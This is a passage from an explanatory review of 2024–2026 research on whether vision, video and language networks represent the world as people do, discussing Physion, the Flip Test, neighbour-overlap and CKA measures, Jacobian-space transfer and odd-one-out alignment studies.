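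The network works with two frames, so it has no memory of an object that went out of sight a second ago. Aw and colleagues didn't test object permanence, which they name as a next step. Their success with children's video is therefore compatible with the failure reported by Su and colleagues. Seeing that a mug is one thing while a hand pushes it is much easier than keeping track of a mug behind a cereal box or the toddler behind the sofa.

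The researchers also compared the network with brains, using scans of people looking at photographs and electrode recordings from the visual cortex of macaques. For each brain area, they fitted a weighted sum of the network's internal values to predict the neural response. Earlier layers were enough to predict the first visual areas as well as the noise in the recordings allows, while later areas needed deeper layers. The match to the early areas also developed first during training. Learning from children's video instead of the usual collections reduced the match to higher visual areas by about 2% for this network and by 10% for V-JEPA 2.

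This is weaker evidence of shared concepts than it may seem, because the fitted formula is itself a trained readout and so has the same weakness as a probe. The pictures were also still, while the network has mostly learned about motion. Aw and colleagues say they have not dealt with named categories, such as kinds of object or activity.

### Equal scores on Physion

A network could score as well as people on a good test of physics and still use different concepts. In *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) investigated this with Physion, a set of 1,200 computer-generated clips. Viewers see the first second and a half of a clip and predict whether two particular objects will touch. About 100 people had judged each clip. For the networks, the researchers trained a probe on some 8,000 other clips with known outcomes, and repeated this with eight different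 random starts.

V-JEPA 2 got 73.2% right and people 74.2%. The near tie conceals large differences between the eight kinds of scene.

| Scene | V-JEPA 2 | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects linked together | 75.6% | 63.8% | +11.8 |
| Towers | 80.3% | 75.5% | +4.8 |
| Containers | 80.8% | 76.0% | +4.8 |
| Collisions | 83.8% | 80.3% | +3.5 |
| Dropped objects | 69.7% | 74.0% | −4.3 |
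| Cloth | 60.9% | 67.7% | −6.8 |
| Dominoes | 58.2% | 68.7% | −10.5 |
| Rolling and sliding | 75.9% | 87.7% | −11.8 |

Li and colleagues warn against reading much into the last row, because some of the clips with ledges depend on how the software draws them. On the dominoes, DINOv2, a network that learned only from still images, scored 57.5%, so whatever V-JEPA 2 had learned about motion barely helped the probe follow a chain of falling tiles.

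The researchers then compared the answers clip by clip. They took the majority answer of the eight probes and the majority answer of the people, and found that the two agreed on 73.6% of clips. They also split the people at random into two halves, whose majorities agreed on 95.2%. To allow for agreement by luck, they used Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each side kept its share of yes answers but gave them at random, about 0.49 in this case. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. It was 0.48 between V-JEPA 2 and people and 0.91 between the two halves of the human group. Li and colleagues conclude that the network reaches human accuracy by a different strategy.

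The gap between 0.48 and 0.91 overstates the difference. If V-JEPA 2 and people made their mistakes independently, they would still agree whenever both were right or both were wrong:

$$0.732 \times 0.742 + 0.268 \times 0.258 \approx 0.61$$

The network and people agree on nearly 74% of clips, so they get more of the same clips wrong than they would if their errors were independent.

The kappa of 0.91 has a different problem, because it compares the majority answers of groups of about 50 people. Suppose 70% of people think the objects in a clip will touch. Two people picked at random will agree about this clip only 58% of the time, while the majorities of two groups of 50 will agree more than 99% of the time. Pooling removes nearly all the disagreement between individuals. A kappa of 0.91 therefore doesn't show that any two people agree that well, and it is a hard standard to apply to a network.

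It would be fairer to ask how often one ordinary person agrees with the human majority. Li and colleagues don't report this, but it can be estimated from their numbers. First, the 74.2% must be the average person's accuracy, not the majority's, because people scored 63.8% on linked objects and a majority can't get that score. With 150 clips of each kind, a majority would score 63.3% if it were right on 95 clips and 64.0% if it were right on 96.

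Second, on some clips most people were wrong. The average person was right on only 30.7% of these and therefore sided with the mistaken majority on the other 69.3%. Li and colleagues describe these clips in one place as the hardest fifth. If they do make up a fifth of the total, the average person agrees with the majority on about

$$74.2\% + 0.2 \times (69.3\% - 30.7\%) \approx 82\%$$

of clips. This corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.65. The majority itself would then be right about 80% of the time, which raises the agreement expected from independent mistakes to 64%. V-JEPA 2, at 74%, is about halfway between a system whose mistakes have nothing to do with ours and an ordinary person. That is still a real difference, and pooling the eight probes probably made it look slightly smaller.

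Some of the remaining difference may be due to the probes. Any two of the eight gave the same answer on only 84% of clips, even though they all used the same frozen encoder. They were right on 91% of the clips they were trained on and 73% of new ones, so they had partly memorised their training set. A different readout might agree with people more or less often.

Li and colleagues suspect that people run a rough simulation of what will happen next, while the networks rely on what is visible in the opening frames. V-JEPA 2 and people disagreed on 10.5% of clips in which the objects were already touching when the clip stopped, so no prediction was needed, compared with 26.8% of the rest. Facts about the unseen part of the clip, such as the length of a chain of collisions, also predicted the disagreements better than anything visible did. But those facts are closely tied to the right answer,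 as Li and colleagues point out, so they might predict the mistakes of almost any system.

The experiment also didn't use V-JEPA 2's predictor, which could have predicted how the scene would continue. The probe read only the encoder's representation of the opening frames. So the study shows that an encoder with a trained probe makes somewhat different mistakes from people, but not whether V-JEPA 2's own predictions fail in the same cases as people's. Someone could test that by running the predictor on the same clips.

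### Where the box tips over

A box near the edge of a table stays put if its centre of mass is over the table and falls if it isn't, so moving it a few millimetres can decide whether it falls. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, November 2026) builds a test from such cases. It comes closer than any of the other tests to measuring whether a system puts the boundary between two physical outcomes in the right place.

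The test has 25 tasks, 10 in a physics simulator and 15 with realistic pictures. They include balls that just fit or don't fit through a gap, seesaws, dominoes and stacks of books. Each of the test's 300 pairs consists of two nearly identical pictures that lead to opposite outcomes. A video model receives one picture and a sentence that names both possible outcomes, and it generates a video of what happens next. Two other AI models classify which outcome the video shows. The video model solves a pair only if both of its videos show the correct outcome, so guessing would solve 25% of pairs.

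The best of the 11 video models, Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, solved only 31.3% of the realistic pairs and 5.3% of the simulated ones. The models fell below chance because they usually produced the same outcome for both pictures, which makes one of the two wrong. Among the videos with a clear result, this happened in 72% of realistic pairs and 89% of simulated ones. Larger models, newer models and models with special training in physics were hardly better.

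Two further experiments used only simulated scenes. In one, Luo and colleagues moved the box (or whatever else decided the outcome) in three equal steps, and only the middle step changed the outcome. The video models changed their prediction about as often on the other two steps as on the middle one. In the other experiment, they moved it through 30 positions. A model that had learned at all that an overhanging box falls should predict more falls as the overhang grows, but the share of falls barely changed across the positions for the three video models in this experiment.

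The pictures contained enough information to work out the answer. Gemini 4 Argon, a model that answers in words, solved 87.3% of the realistic pairs, and 93.3% when it could write code to measure the picture. When it couldn't measure, its errors were concentrated near the boundary, where it was right on only 38% of pictures. People would probably make mistakes there too, but Luo and colleagues did not test people.

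Some of the errors come from generating the video rather than predicting the outcome. Even when the researchers told Gemini Omni Flash which outcome to show, it got more than a quarter of the pairs wrong. The scoring is also strict, because it counts a video as wrong if it is unclear or if the two judges disagree about it. This makes the comparison with the 25% expected from guessing a little unfair, since guessing never produces an unclear answer.

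The models rarely generated different outcomes for the two videos in a pair, but the cases where they did are informative. Across all 11 models, there were 362 realistic pairs in which both videos were clear and the outcomes differed. The model got both outcomes right in 307 of these (85%), compared with 60 of 102 such simulated pairs (59%), which is not much better than chance. So the models do pick up something in realistic pictures, perhaps because a cup that is about to fall often looks precarious in ways unrelated to its centre of mass. In the simulated pairs, the position of the box is the only clue, and the models mostly fail to use it.

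None of the 11 is strictly a video learner, since they all take written instructions. V-JEPA was not among them, and a network like it, which predicts representations and doesn't have to draw anything, might do better. V-JEPA's 98.1% on support doesn't show whether it would, because a system can find a box hovering in mid-air surprising without knowing how far a box can stick out before it falls. To test whether V-JEPA knows the tipping point, someone would have to show it each box both staying and falling, and check whether the outcome that surprises it changes at the right position.

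A kitchen robot needs to know exactly where objects are, because a small change in position can make them dangerous. A glass near the edge of the counter may tip if it is moved slightly farther out, and a child may be able to reach a pan handle that sticks out a little too far over the edge of the stove. A robot that gives nearly the same forecast for both positions of the glass will leave it where it is. Luo and colleagues suggest training future models on pairs of scenes that look alike but end differently, so that the models learn to represent them differently. That might well work for boxes and glasses, but people would again have chosen which differences the system should notice.

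## Whether models trained on different data come to represent the world alike

Researchers can test the Platonic Representation Hypothesis without collecting human judgments. They show pictures to one network and captions of the same pictures to another, then check whether pictures that the first network represents as similar have captions that the second represents as similar.

Researchers can compare two networks by looking at which items each one places close together and which it places far apart. They can't compare the networks' lists of numbers directly, because one network may use 768 numbers per item and another 4,096, and the fifth number in one list has nothing to do with the fifth in the other.

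### Counting shared neighbours

Most of the debate is about a measure called *mutual nearest-neighbour overlap*. For each item, the software lists the *k* items closest to it in network A and the *k* closest in network B. It works out what share of the two lists is the same and averages this over all *n* items:

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_k^A(i) \cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

Here is an invented example with five items and *k* = 2.

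| Item | Closest two in the image network | Closest two in the language model | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | Bowl, pan | Bowl, pan | 2 of 2 |
| Bowl | Mug, pan | Mug, pan | 2 of 2 |
| Pan | Bowl, mug | Mug, bowl | 2 of 2 |
| Cat | Dog, pan | Dog, bowl | 1 of 2 |
| Dog | Cat, pan | Cat, bowl | 1 of 2 |

The overlap is (1 + 1 + 1 + ½ + ½) / 5 = 0.8. Randomly chosen neighbours would give an expected overlap of *k*/(*n* − 1), which is 0.5 here.

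The two networks' lists for the mug match partly because the bowl and the pan are the only other kitchen things. If someone added a thousand more mugs, the image network might list mugs photographed from the same side, while the language model might list mugs whose captions name the same maker. Both would still separate mugs from animals, but their lists might have nothing in common.

In 2024 Huh and colleagues applied this measure, with *k* = 10, to 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. They found that more capable language models had neighbour lists that overlapped more with those of a vision network. This became the best-known evidence for their hypothesis. The overlap was modest, though. A typical pair, the vision network DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama, scored 0.135, compared with about 0.01 for random lists. This means the two models shared, on average, between one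 and two of an item's ten neighbours.

### From a thousand pictures to fifteen million

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, looked for neighbours of the same 1,024 items in much larger collections, the largest with 15 million pictures and captions. The overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with *k* = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with *k* = 1. It fell much less for pairs of language models and pairs of vision networks, so the measure doesn't produce a drop this large for every pair of networks.

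When Koepke and colleagues instead increased *k* in proportion to the collection's size, always taking the closest 1%, the overlap between vision and language stayed about the same. Huh and colleagues had also used about 1%, or 10 neighbours out of 1,024.

In a collection of 15 million, the closest 1% is 150,000 items, which could include every mug, bowl and pan. If two networks agreed on which 150,000 items are closest to a given mug but ranked those items in unrelated orders, their overlap at 1% would be 1. At *k* = 10 it would be 10 in 150,000, or about 0.00007. We should therefore expect a stable overlap at 1% and a steep fall at *k* = 10 if vision and language networks share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

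The real networks share slightly more than broad categories. If they overlapped by 0.135 at the 1% scale but ordered the items within that 1% at random, the overlap at *k* = 10 would be about 0.00001, hundreds of times lower than the measured 0.008. But most of the matches that survived in the large collections were near-duplicates, such as the same photograph cropped a few pixels differently, which networks can match without sharing any concept.

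A caption also leaves out most of what is in a picture, which alone could explain the poor match. To check this, Koepke and colleagues paired ImageNet photographs with descriptions of up to 500 words, written by Google's Gemini. For each network, they ranked all pairs of photographs by how far apart the network placed them, then measured how well the rankings agreed. Agreement between vision and language networks rose as descriptions lengthened to between 100 and 250 words, then levelled off at 51–58% of the agreement between two vision networks.

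Other figures from this experiment fit their account less well. Among photographs of a single class, where only fine distinctions remain, agreement between vision and language networks was 77–85% of the agreement between two vision networks. The ratio was similar for the average positions of whole classes, at 84% (0.79 for vision and language, 0.94 for two vision networks). So with detailed descriptions, the networks seem to agree on some distinctions within a category.

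The trend that Huh and colleagues reported has also weakened. Koepke and colleagues repeated the original test with 55 language models, including recent ones. When they ranked the models by tests of reasoning and general knowledge, the newest models no longer matched DINOv2 better than older ones. The trend partly continued when they ranked the models by how well they predict text.

They also compared a language model with VideoMAE-v2, a video network, on a collection of 100,000 clips. Again, overlap for small *k* fell as the collection grew, while overlap at 1% stayed stable. Of their tests, this is the most relevant to systems that learn from video, though they tried fewer models and smaller collections than they did for pictures.

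Sharing broad categories with a language model would mean that the kitchen robot could distinguish a kitchen with people in it from an empty garden. Its engineer worried about mistakes that involve much finer distinctions, such as taking a toddler under a blanket for laundry.

### Correcting the scores

Another group of measures compares whole arrangements of items instead of short lists of neighbours. The most common is *centred kernel alignment*, or CKA. It makes a table for each network showing how similar every pair of items is, then measures how well the two tables match, from 0 to 1.

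*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways larger networks can get higher similarity scores without being more alike. Width can raise scores because, when networks use thousands of numbers per item and the test has only a thousand items, CKA can be well above zero even for unrelated networks. Depth can raise them because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Networks with 12 and 24 layers offer 288 pairs, while networks with 24 and 80 layers offer 1,920, so the best score will tend to be higher by chance alone.

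To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the items of one network so that pictures no longer go with their own captions. They recompute the score, including the choice of the best layers, and repeat this many times. From the shuffled scores they take a threshold *c* that luck alone rarely exceeds, and rescale the real score:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \frac{\max(s - c,\, 0)}{s_{\max} - c}$$

If the raw score is 0.40 and the threshold 0.30, for example, the corrected score is 0.10 / 0.70, or about 0.14.

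After this correction, the rise in CKA with model size largely disappeared. Neighbour overlap between vision and language models stayed well above chance, although the distances between neighbours did not match. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a narrower hypothesis, named after Plato's student Aristotle, that networks come to place the same things near each other but do not come to share an overall arrangement.

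Koepke and colleagues interpret the result differently. With about a thousand items, an item's ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1% of the collection, so the agreement that remained after the correction is not really local. They think it is the same agreement about broad categories that they had found themselves.

In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues tried to settle the dispute in *From Plato to Aristotle* by ordering the measures by strength. One measure is stronger than another if every pair of networks that passes it also passes the other. For example, if one network's distances are the squares of another's, each item's neighbours come in the same order in both, so the networks agree completely on neighbour lists but not on distances. The Platonic hypothesis amounts to agreement on all distances, which is at the top of this order, but most of the evidence for it comes from neighbour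 lists, which are near the bottom.

Shi and colleagues also object to both earlier papers. They argue that correcting for the choice of the best layers can remove a real trend. In one family of language models, the correction changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85, and they could predict the drop from the language models' features alone. When they compared fixed layers instead, the corrected CKA still rose with model size. They conclude that whether the overall arrangement converges remains an open question. Against Koepke and colleagues, they point out that an item's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it in a larger collection, so at least part of the fall from 0.135 to 0.008 comes from testing finer distinctions.

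That second objection changes little, because Koepke and colleagues' argument relies on the question becoming finer. They claim that vision and language networks disagree on fine questions, and nothing in the later paper contradicts this. The objection about layers is more serious, because it means nobody has yet shown that the convergence of the overall arrangement is an illusion.

### Networks that have learned nothing

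Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 language models with one another on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness, then did the same with untrained copies that had random weights. The average similarity, measured by CKA, was 0.864 between two untrained networks and 0.612 between two trained ones. Neighbour overlap was also higher between untrained networks, at 0.592 compared with 0.435.

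An untrained network has no concepts, so a high score alone isn't evidence of shared concepts. All these networks have similar designs and receive the same text, so even with random weights they probably give similar lists to problems that share many words. During training, each network learns distinctions of its own, which can lower the score even as the networks learn more about the world.

The size of the difference is uncertain. Elsewhere in their paper, Usama and Chang report a CKA between 0.83 and 0.90 for the trained models on subsets of the same problems, and they don't explain why this is so much higher than 0.612. But the direction of the difference still shows that researchers need to compare trained networks with untrained ones. Correcting by shuffling can't replace this comparison, because it removes the similarity that arises by chance, not the similarity that two untrained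 networks have because they read the same text.

This problem affects comparisons between vision and language models less. One network receives pixels and the other receives words, so they share no input that random weights could preserve. A modest overlap between DINOv2 and a language model is therefore better evidence of learned similarity than a CKA of 0.9 between two language models.

Usama and Chang also found that information about whether a model's answer would be correct was weakly decodable across models but had little causal effect on their answers. They trained a probe on one model to predict whether its answer would be correct, then applied the probe to another model. It was right 66% of the time, slightly better than the 63% from always giving the more common verdict. When they removed the information that the probe relied on, only 1.5% to 5.5% of the models' answers changed.

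### World models on five simulated tasks

Learning from pictures and captions is quite different from learning to predict what will happen next. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, August 2026) came closer to the second by comparing networks that predict the results of actions. The networks learned five simulated tasks, including moving through a maze, pushing a block and handling a rope.

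Like V-JEPA 2-AC, each system had a frozen encoder and a predictor that took actions into account, but here the encoder had learned from photographs. Li and colleagues varied the encoder but kept the design of the predictor the same. Their encoders were:

- four sizes of DINOv2, which learned from pictures without captions;
- SigLIP, which learned from pictures with captions;
- MAE, which learned to fill in hidden pixels;
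- ResNet, an older design that passes small filters over the picture.

The predictor for the smallest DINOv2 performed best overall, so it served as the reference for measuring neighbour overlap with the other predictors during training. On most tasks, the predictors for SigLIP and MAE became more like the reference, but the predictor for ResNet did not.

The predictors seem to have become more alike because they learned to predict the same events, not just because their encoders were already alike. Early in training, the predictors usually overlapped less than their encoders did. The overlap between predictors often rose again later, although they did not generally become more like their own encoders. With longer training, the overlap rose in some cases and fell in others, so the predictors did not steadily approach a single arrangement.

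Li and colleagues then tested whether one predictor could work with another's representations. They connected the first three of one predictor's six layers to the last three of another's, training only the small networks that joined them. The table gives the share of tasks that the combined systems solved.

| First half | Second half | Maze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 90% | 62% |
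| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 76% | 64% |
| SigLIP | MAE | 88% | 50% |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 84% | 42% |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 74% | 2% |
| MAE | SigLIP | 72% | 0% |

With their own halves, the DINOv2 and SigLIP systems solved every maze task, and 90% and 86% of the wall tasks, in which the system has to steer through a gap. Exchanging halves therefore lowered the success rate fairly little in the maze, but always lowered it a lot on the wall tasks, where systems with MAE as the first half solved almost none. MAE was already weaker on these tasks before the exchange, and a small connecting network can't supply information that the first half never computed.

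This is the best evidence so far that world models with different starting points converge, but the starting points weren't very different. The predictors had the same design and saw the same simulated events. The system with the one really different encoder, ResNet, didn't converge with the others. It was also the worst at planning on most of the tasks, so it may have stayed apart because of its design or because it learned less. The simulated worlds were made up of blocks, ropes and walls, so even full convergence would be evidence only about physical concepts.

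### Turning one model's concepts into another's

Two networks might place the same items close together and still use them differently. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, November 2026) therefore compares how representations affect a network's output. For each word, it uses a tool called the Jacobian lens to find the direction in a network's latent space that most increases the network's tendency to produce that word. For example, adding a little of the "elephant" direction to the representation makes the network more likely to answer "elephant".

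If two networks relate their words in the same way, the angles between these directions should be the same in both, and a rotation alone should map one set onto the other. Murphy and Brostow fitted such a rotation on some words and tested it on others. Between language models of different families, it achieved 92% of the effect of the best linear map, which can also stretch and shear.

The method also worked between language and vision. Llama had only read text, while Qwen3-VL answers questions about pictures. When the difference between Llama's "elephant" and "dog" directions was rotated and added to Qwen3-VL's representation of a photograph, Qwen3-VL reported an elephant where the photograph showed a dog. In pictures made of two dogs side by side, changing the representation of only one half led the model to report the new object in that half and not in the other in 92% of tests. These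 experiments test whether the model uses the directions to produce its answers, which measuring neighbour overlap can't do.

But Qwen3-VL had already learned to connect pictures with text during training, so Murphy and Brostow turned to 19 image classifiers that had learned only to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. A rotated direction from a language model raised the odds of the intended class about twentyfold. The effect appeared in all 437 pairs of classifier and language model, but on a logarithmic scale it was only 23% as large as the effect of the classifier's own direction. For directions transferred from a classifier to a language model, the figure was 20%.

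About two-thirds of the effect also applied to related classes, so a direction for one kind of dog would mostly make the classifier favour dogs in general. The intended class gained more than all its relatives in 47% of tests, compared with 29% expected by chance. Here too, vision and language match more closely on broad categories than on fine ones.

### What word labels contribute

Murphy and Brostow describe these classifiers as free of text because their training labels were numbers instead of words. A photograph of a goldfish, for example, came with a number such as 2. But people had chosen the 1,000 classes from a dictionary of English nouns and decided which photographs belong to each. Training then rewarded the classifiers for drawing the same boundaries, so any direction they have for "goldfish" is there because someone made goldfish a class.

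But the numbered labels didn't encode how the classes relate to each other. Under the labels, a goldfish is as different from a shark as from a teapot. If the classifier's directions for goldfish and shark are close together, as they are in a language model, it must have learned this from the photographs. So the result supports a limited form of the convergence view. Once a system has human categories, it can use the appearance of things alone to recover some of the relations between those categories that language also reflects. The result can't show that a system without labels would form those categories.

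Testing this requires networks that learned without labels, and their results are worse. Murphy and Brostow tested DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 by adding a simple trained readout for the classes. The neighbour overlap between their directions and those of language models was 0.140, lower than the 0.174 obtained after replacing the encoder's layers with random ones, and it fell further for larger encoders. Yet by the usual measures, these networks' representations resemble those of language models. Networks trained without labels may arrange pictures somewhat as language does but not organise their outputs around the same words. Alternatively, the method may not suit them, because it needs an output for every word and a readout added afterwards may be a poor substitute.

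The paper's supplement includes V-JEPA 2, and the result at first looks much better. Murphy and Brostow compared it with two networks trained to classify clips of hand movements, such as pushing something from left to right. One rotation mapped directions for unfamiliar actions to and from V-JEPA 2 about as well as the best linear map. The agreement dropped sharply when they replaced the layers of V-JEPA 2's encoder with random ones, so the encoder contributed a lot to it.

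But the outputs came from V-JEPA 2's four-layer probe, which Meta had trained on 174 human labels for these actions. The other two networks had learned from the same labels, so the labels may have determined which groupings the test could find. The result shows that what V-JEPA 2 learned from unlabelled video can support human action categories in roughly the same way as labelled training. It doesn't show whether V-JEPA 2 uses those categories in its own predictions.

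### Towards language?

If vision and language networks are becoming more alike, most of the change may be on one side. In *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis*, Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026) argued in May that vision converges towards language. They propose that all sufficiently powerful networks, whatever they learn from, end up organising meaning the way language does.

Neighbour overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't reveal this. Zhang and colleagues used a measure that makes a round trip:

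1. Start with an item, such as a picture of a mug with its caption.
2. Find its ten nearest neighbours in the language model.
3. For each of these, find the ten nearest neighbours in the vision network.
4. Count a success if the mug is among them.

They then made the same trip with the two networks swapped. Across 22 vision networks and 29 language models, the trip succeeded for 57.7% of items when the first step was in the language model and for 56.6% when it was in the vision network. Starting in the language model succeeded more often in 530 of the 638 pairs. For networks that learn from point clouds, which record the three-dimensional shapes of objects, the corresponding figures were 62.8% and 59.8%.

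The difference for vision is about one item in a hundred, and it has a simpler explanation. Zhang and colleagues found that language models pack their items more tightly. In experiments with artificial data, a difference in density alone made the round trip succeed more often in one direction. They regard density as the mechanism behind the convergence, but it could produce the same figures without any convergence.

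Zhang and colleagues also measured only finished networks. To show that vision moves towards language, researchers would have to follow networks during training, or at least find that better ones are closer to it. Zhang and colleagues leave the first to future work, and the difference they found did not depend on the size of the networks. The largest difference, 72.0% against 67.4%, was between point clouds and vision, with no language involved.

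If the claim were true, it would count against the partial-overlap view, because a good enough video learner would then organise even scenes of lending and stealing as a language model does, without learning from language. But the tests used captioned Wikipedia pictures and 3D models of objects, so they mostly covered things that a camera can show. The partial-overlap view already predicts agreement about these.

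A better test would measure the overlap separately for descriptions of visible things, such as a pan on a shelf, and for descriptions of what people agreed or intended. The partial-overlap view predicts a much lower overlap for agreements and intentions. This is certain for the identical clips of the borrowed and the stolen pan, because a language model given "she had permission" and "she did not ask" can place the two cases far apart and a video network can't. Huh and colleagues expected such limits where one kind of data contains information that the other lacks. For social concepts, much of the dispute is therefore about how often the footage contains the missing information, and measuring the similarity between finished networks can't show that.

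## Whether vision models group things as people do, and what language adds

Two networks can arrange pictures the same way and still group them differently from people. Researchers therefore need to compare the networks with human judgments, which they usually collect by showing people three things and asking which one doesn't belong.

### Picking the odd one out

In the *odd-one-out task*, a person sees photographs of three objects and picks the one that differs most from the other two, without being told what kind of difference counts. Each answer shows which two objects the person considers most alike, and with enough answers researchers can map how similar people find the objects in a large set. The best-known collection of these answers, THINGS, covers 1,854 kinds of object, each with an everyday English name. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*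 (2023) reports that it contains 4.70 million answers from 12,340 people.

For a network, researchers calculate the answer from its representation. They take the lists of numbers for the three pictures and work out how closely each pair of lists points in the same direction:

$$S_{ij} = \frac{x_i \cdot x_j}{\lVert x_i \rVert\, \lVert x_j \rVert}$$

This *cosine similarity* is 1 for lists that point the same way and 0 for lists at right angles. The two pictures with the highest similarity count as the closest pair, and the third is the odd one out.

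Suppose a network turned a lizard into (2, 2, 1), a fern into (2, 1, 2) and a fish into (1, 2, −2). Real lists have hundreds of numbers, but the calculation is the same. Each of these lists has length 3, so the similarities are:

- lizard and fern: (4 + 2 + 2) / 9 ≈ 0.89
- lizard and fish: (2 + 4 − 2) / 9 ≈ 0.44
- fern and fish: (2 + 2 − 4) / 9 = 0

The network's odd one out is the fish, whereas most people would probably pick the fern. A further formula turns the similarities into probabilities:

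$$p(\text{lizard, fern}) = \frac{e^{0.89}}{e^{0.89} + e^{0.44} + e^{0}} \approx 0.49$$

The other two pairs get 0.31 and 0.20, so the fish is not a confident choice. The choice is also easy to reverse. If we double the second number in each list and ignore the third, the similarity of lizard and fish rises to 0.98, above the 0.95 for lizard and fern, and the fern becomes the odd one out. Researchers can learn such a reweighting, called a *linear transformation*, from human answers. Like a probe, the transformation shows what someone could recover from the representation, while the untransformed similarities show how the network itself arranges things.

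Guessing would match a person's answer a third of the time. No model can reach 100%, because people disagree about triplets such as a knife, a table and a candelabra. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) estimates the highest possible score on THINGS at 67.22%, based on 1,000 triplets with 25 answers each.

### Size, training task and data

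Muttenthaler and colleagues compared many vision networks with these answers. A network's size and design made little difference to how well it agreed with people. Its accuracy at naming the photographs in ImageNet was also almost unrelated to that agreement, with a correlation of 0.099. This is some evidence against the idea that better networks approach a representation that people share.

The training task and the training pictures mattered much more. Among networks that learned without labels, for example, SimCLR and MoCo-v2 did better than several rivals. All of these networks learn to give similar lists of numbers to two altered copies of the same picture, but SimCLR and MoCo-v2 also learn to give dissimilar lists to different pictures.

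Agreement also depended on the kind of object. Networks represented food and animals well but did poorly on things to do with sport or royalty. This pattern fits the partial-overlap view, because fur and feathers are visible in pictures, while a crown is royal because of what people do with it. Networks trained on captioned pictures did much better on sports objects, but so did a very large network trained on three billion labelled photographs, which suggests that captions were not essential.

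Training on more captioned pictures seemed to help little. The collections ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion pictures, but after a linear transformation all the networks trained on them scored between 60% and 61.5%.

### Dogs and chairs, animals and furniture

A single score on THINGS can't show whether a network has our category "dog", our category "animal" or both. To separate these, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues collected new answers from 473 people (*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025). Some triplets showed two things from one category and one from another, such as two dogs and a chair. Others showed three things from the same category. The rest showed three things from different categories, such as a dog, a fish and a chair, for which people often have to use broader categories like "animal".

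The table shows how often each system agreed with the majority of people. All the systems except Gemini are networks of the same basic design and size.

| System | What it learned from | Two dogs and a chair | Three dogs | Dog, fish and chair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv1 | Pictures only | 90.1% | 62.9% | 52.4% |
| DINOv2 | Pictures only | 89.7% | 57.7% | 57.4% |
| SigLIP | Pictures with captions | 82.0% | 53.4% | 46.9% |
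| CapPa | Writing captions for pictures | 70.4% | 49.4% | 43.0% |
| ViT-B | Pictures with category labels | 88.7% | 46.0% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Text, pictures and other data | 89.9% | 61.3% | 61.3% |
| One person | | 89.2% | 65.9% | 61.9% |

On everyday categories, the two networks that learned from pictures alone agree with the majority about as often as a single person does. This is good evidence for the convergence view, at least for things like dogs and chairs. On broader categories they do less well, but still better than the networks of the same size that learned from captions or labels. The table shows that a network can get fairly close to human groupings without language, but not that language made things worse, because the networks also differed in the pictures they learned from.

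ViT-B scores barely above chance on the broader categories, perhaps because its training labels don't encode how the classes relate to each other. But a ResNet-50 also trained on labels scored higher, reaching 46.5% on the same triplets.

The order changes after a linear transformation learned from the THINGS answers. On the broader categories, SigLIP then scores 68.2%, CapPa 66.7%, DINOv2 66.1% and DINOv1 57.8%. So the information needed for human groupings is present in DINOv2 almost as fully as in SigLIP, but neither network arranges its representation that way by itself. (A network can score higher than one person here, because it only has to match the majority while individual people have their own quirks.)

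*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) offers a reason for the mismatch. It broke the odd-one-out choices of people and networks into separate dimensions and found that people relied mostly on what things are, while networks relied mostly on how they look. For example, the ViT-B in the table placed lizards close to some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds.

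Muttenthaler and colleagues then tried to correct this. They fitted a transformation of a large SigLIP network to the THINGS answers, used it to generate many artificial odd-one-out answers for ImageNet photographs, and trained the other networks to reproduce them. Afterwards, every network scored between 65.7% and 68.6% on the broader categories, and lizards moved closer to other animals. The networks also became less certain about the triplets that people took longer to decide. Before the correction, the networks' uncertainty about broader categories had almost no connection to how long people took.

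### The same pictures with and without labels

To measure what language adds, researchers have to compare networks that differ only in whether they learned with language. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to this. Its 27 networks include several of the same design that learned from the same ImageNet photographs, some with category labels and some without.

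They used a stricter test than the usual comparison of similarities. Imagine two maps of the same 1,854 towns, with the names removed from one. If the distances on both maps agree well enough, someone could work out which town is which from the distances alone. One map here is the arrangement that people's THINGS answers imply, and the other is the network's. The software looks for the pairing of objects that minimises

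$$\sum_{i,j,k,l} (D_{ij} - D'_{kl})^2\, \Gamma_{ik}\, \Gamma_{jl}$$

where *D* is the distance between two objects for people, *D′* is the distance between two objects in the network, and Γ shows how strongly the software pairs an object on the human map with one on the network's. It then counts how many objects it paired with themselves, and how many it paired with something in the same broad category, such as food or furniture.

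The first three rows of the table are for networks with the same design, a 101-layer ResNet, trained on the same photographs. CLIP, in the last row, learned from other collections to match pictures with captions. The correlations in the second column come from the usual comparison and are typical values for each kind of training.

| Training | Correlation with people | Paired with the same object | Paired within the same category |
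|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures only (SimCLR) | about 0.4 | chance | about 15% (chance) |
| Labels | about 0.4 | about 10% | over 40% |
| Pictures only, then labels | about 0.45 | about 10% | over 40% |
| Captions (best CLIP networks) | about 0.5 | about 20% | about 50% |

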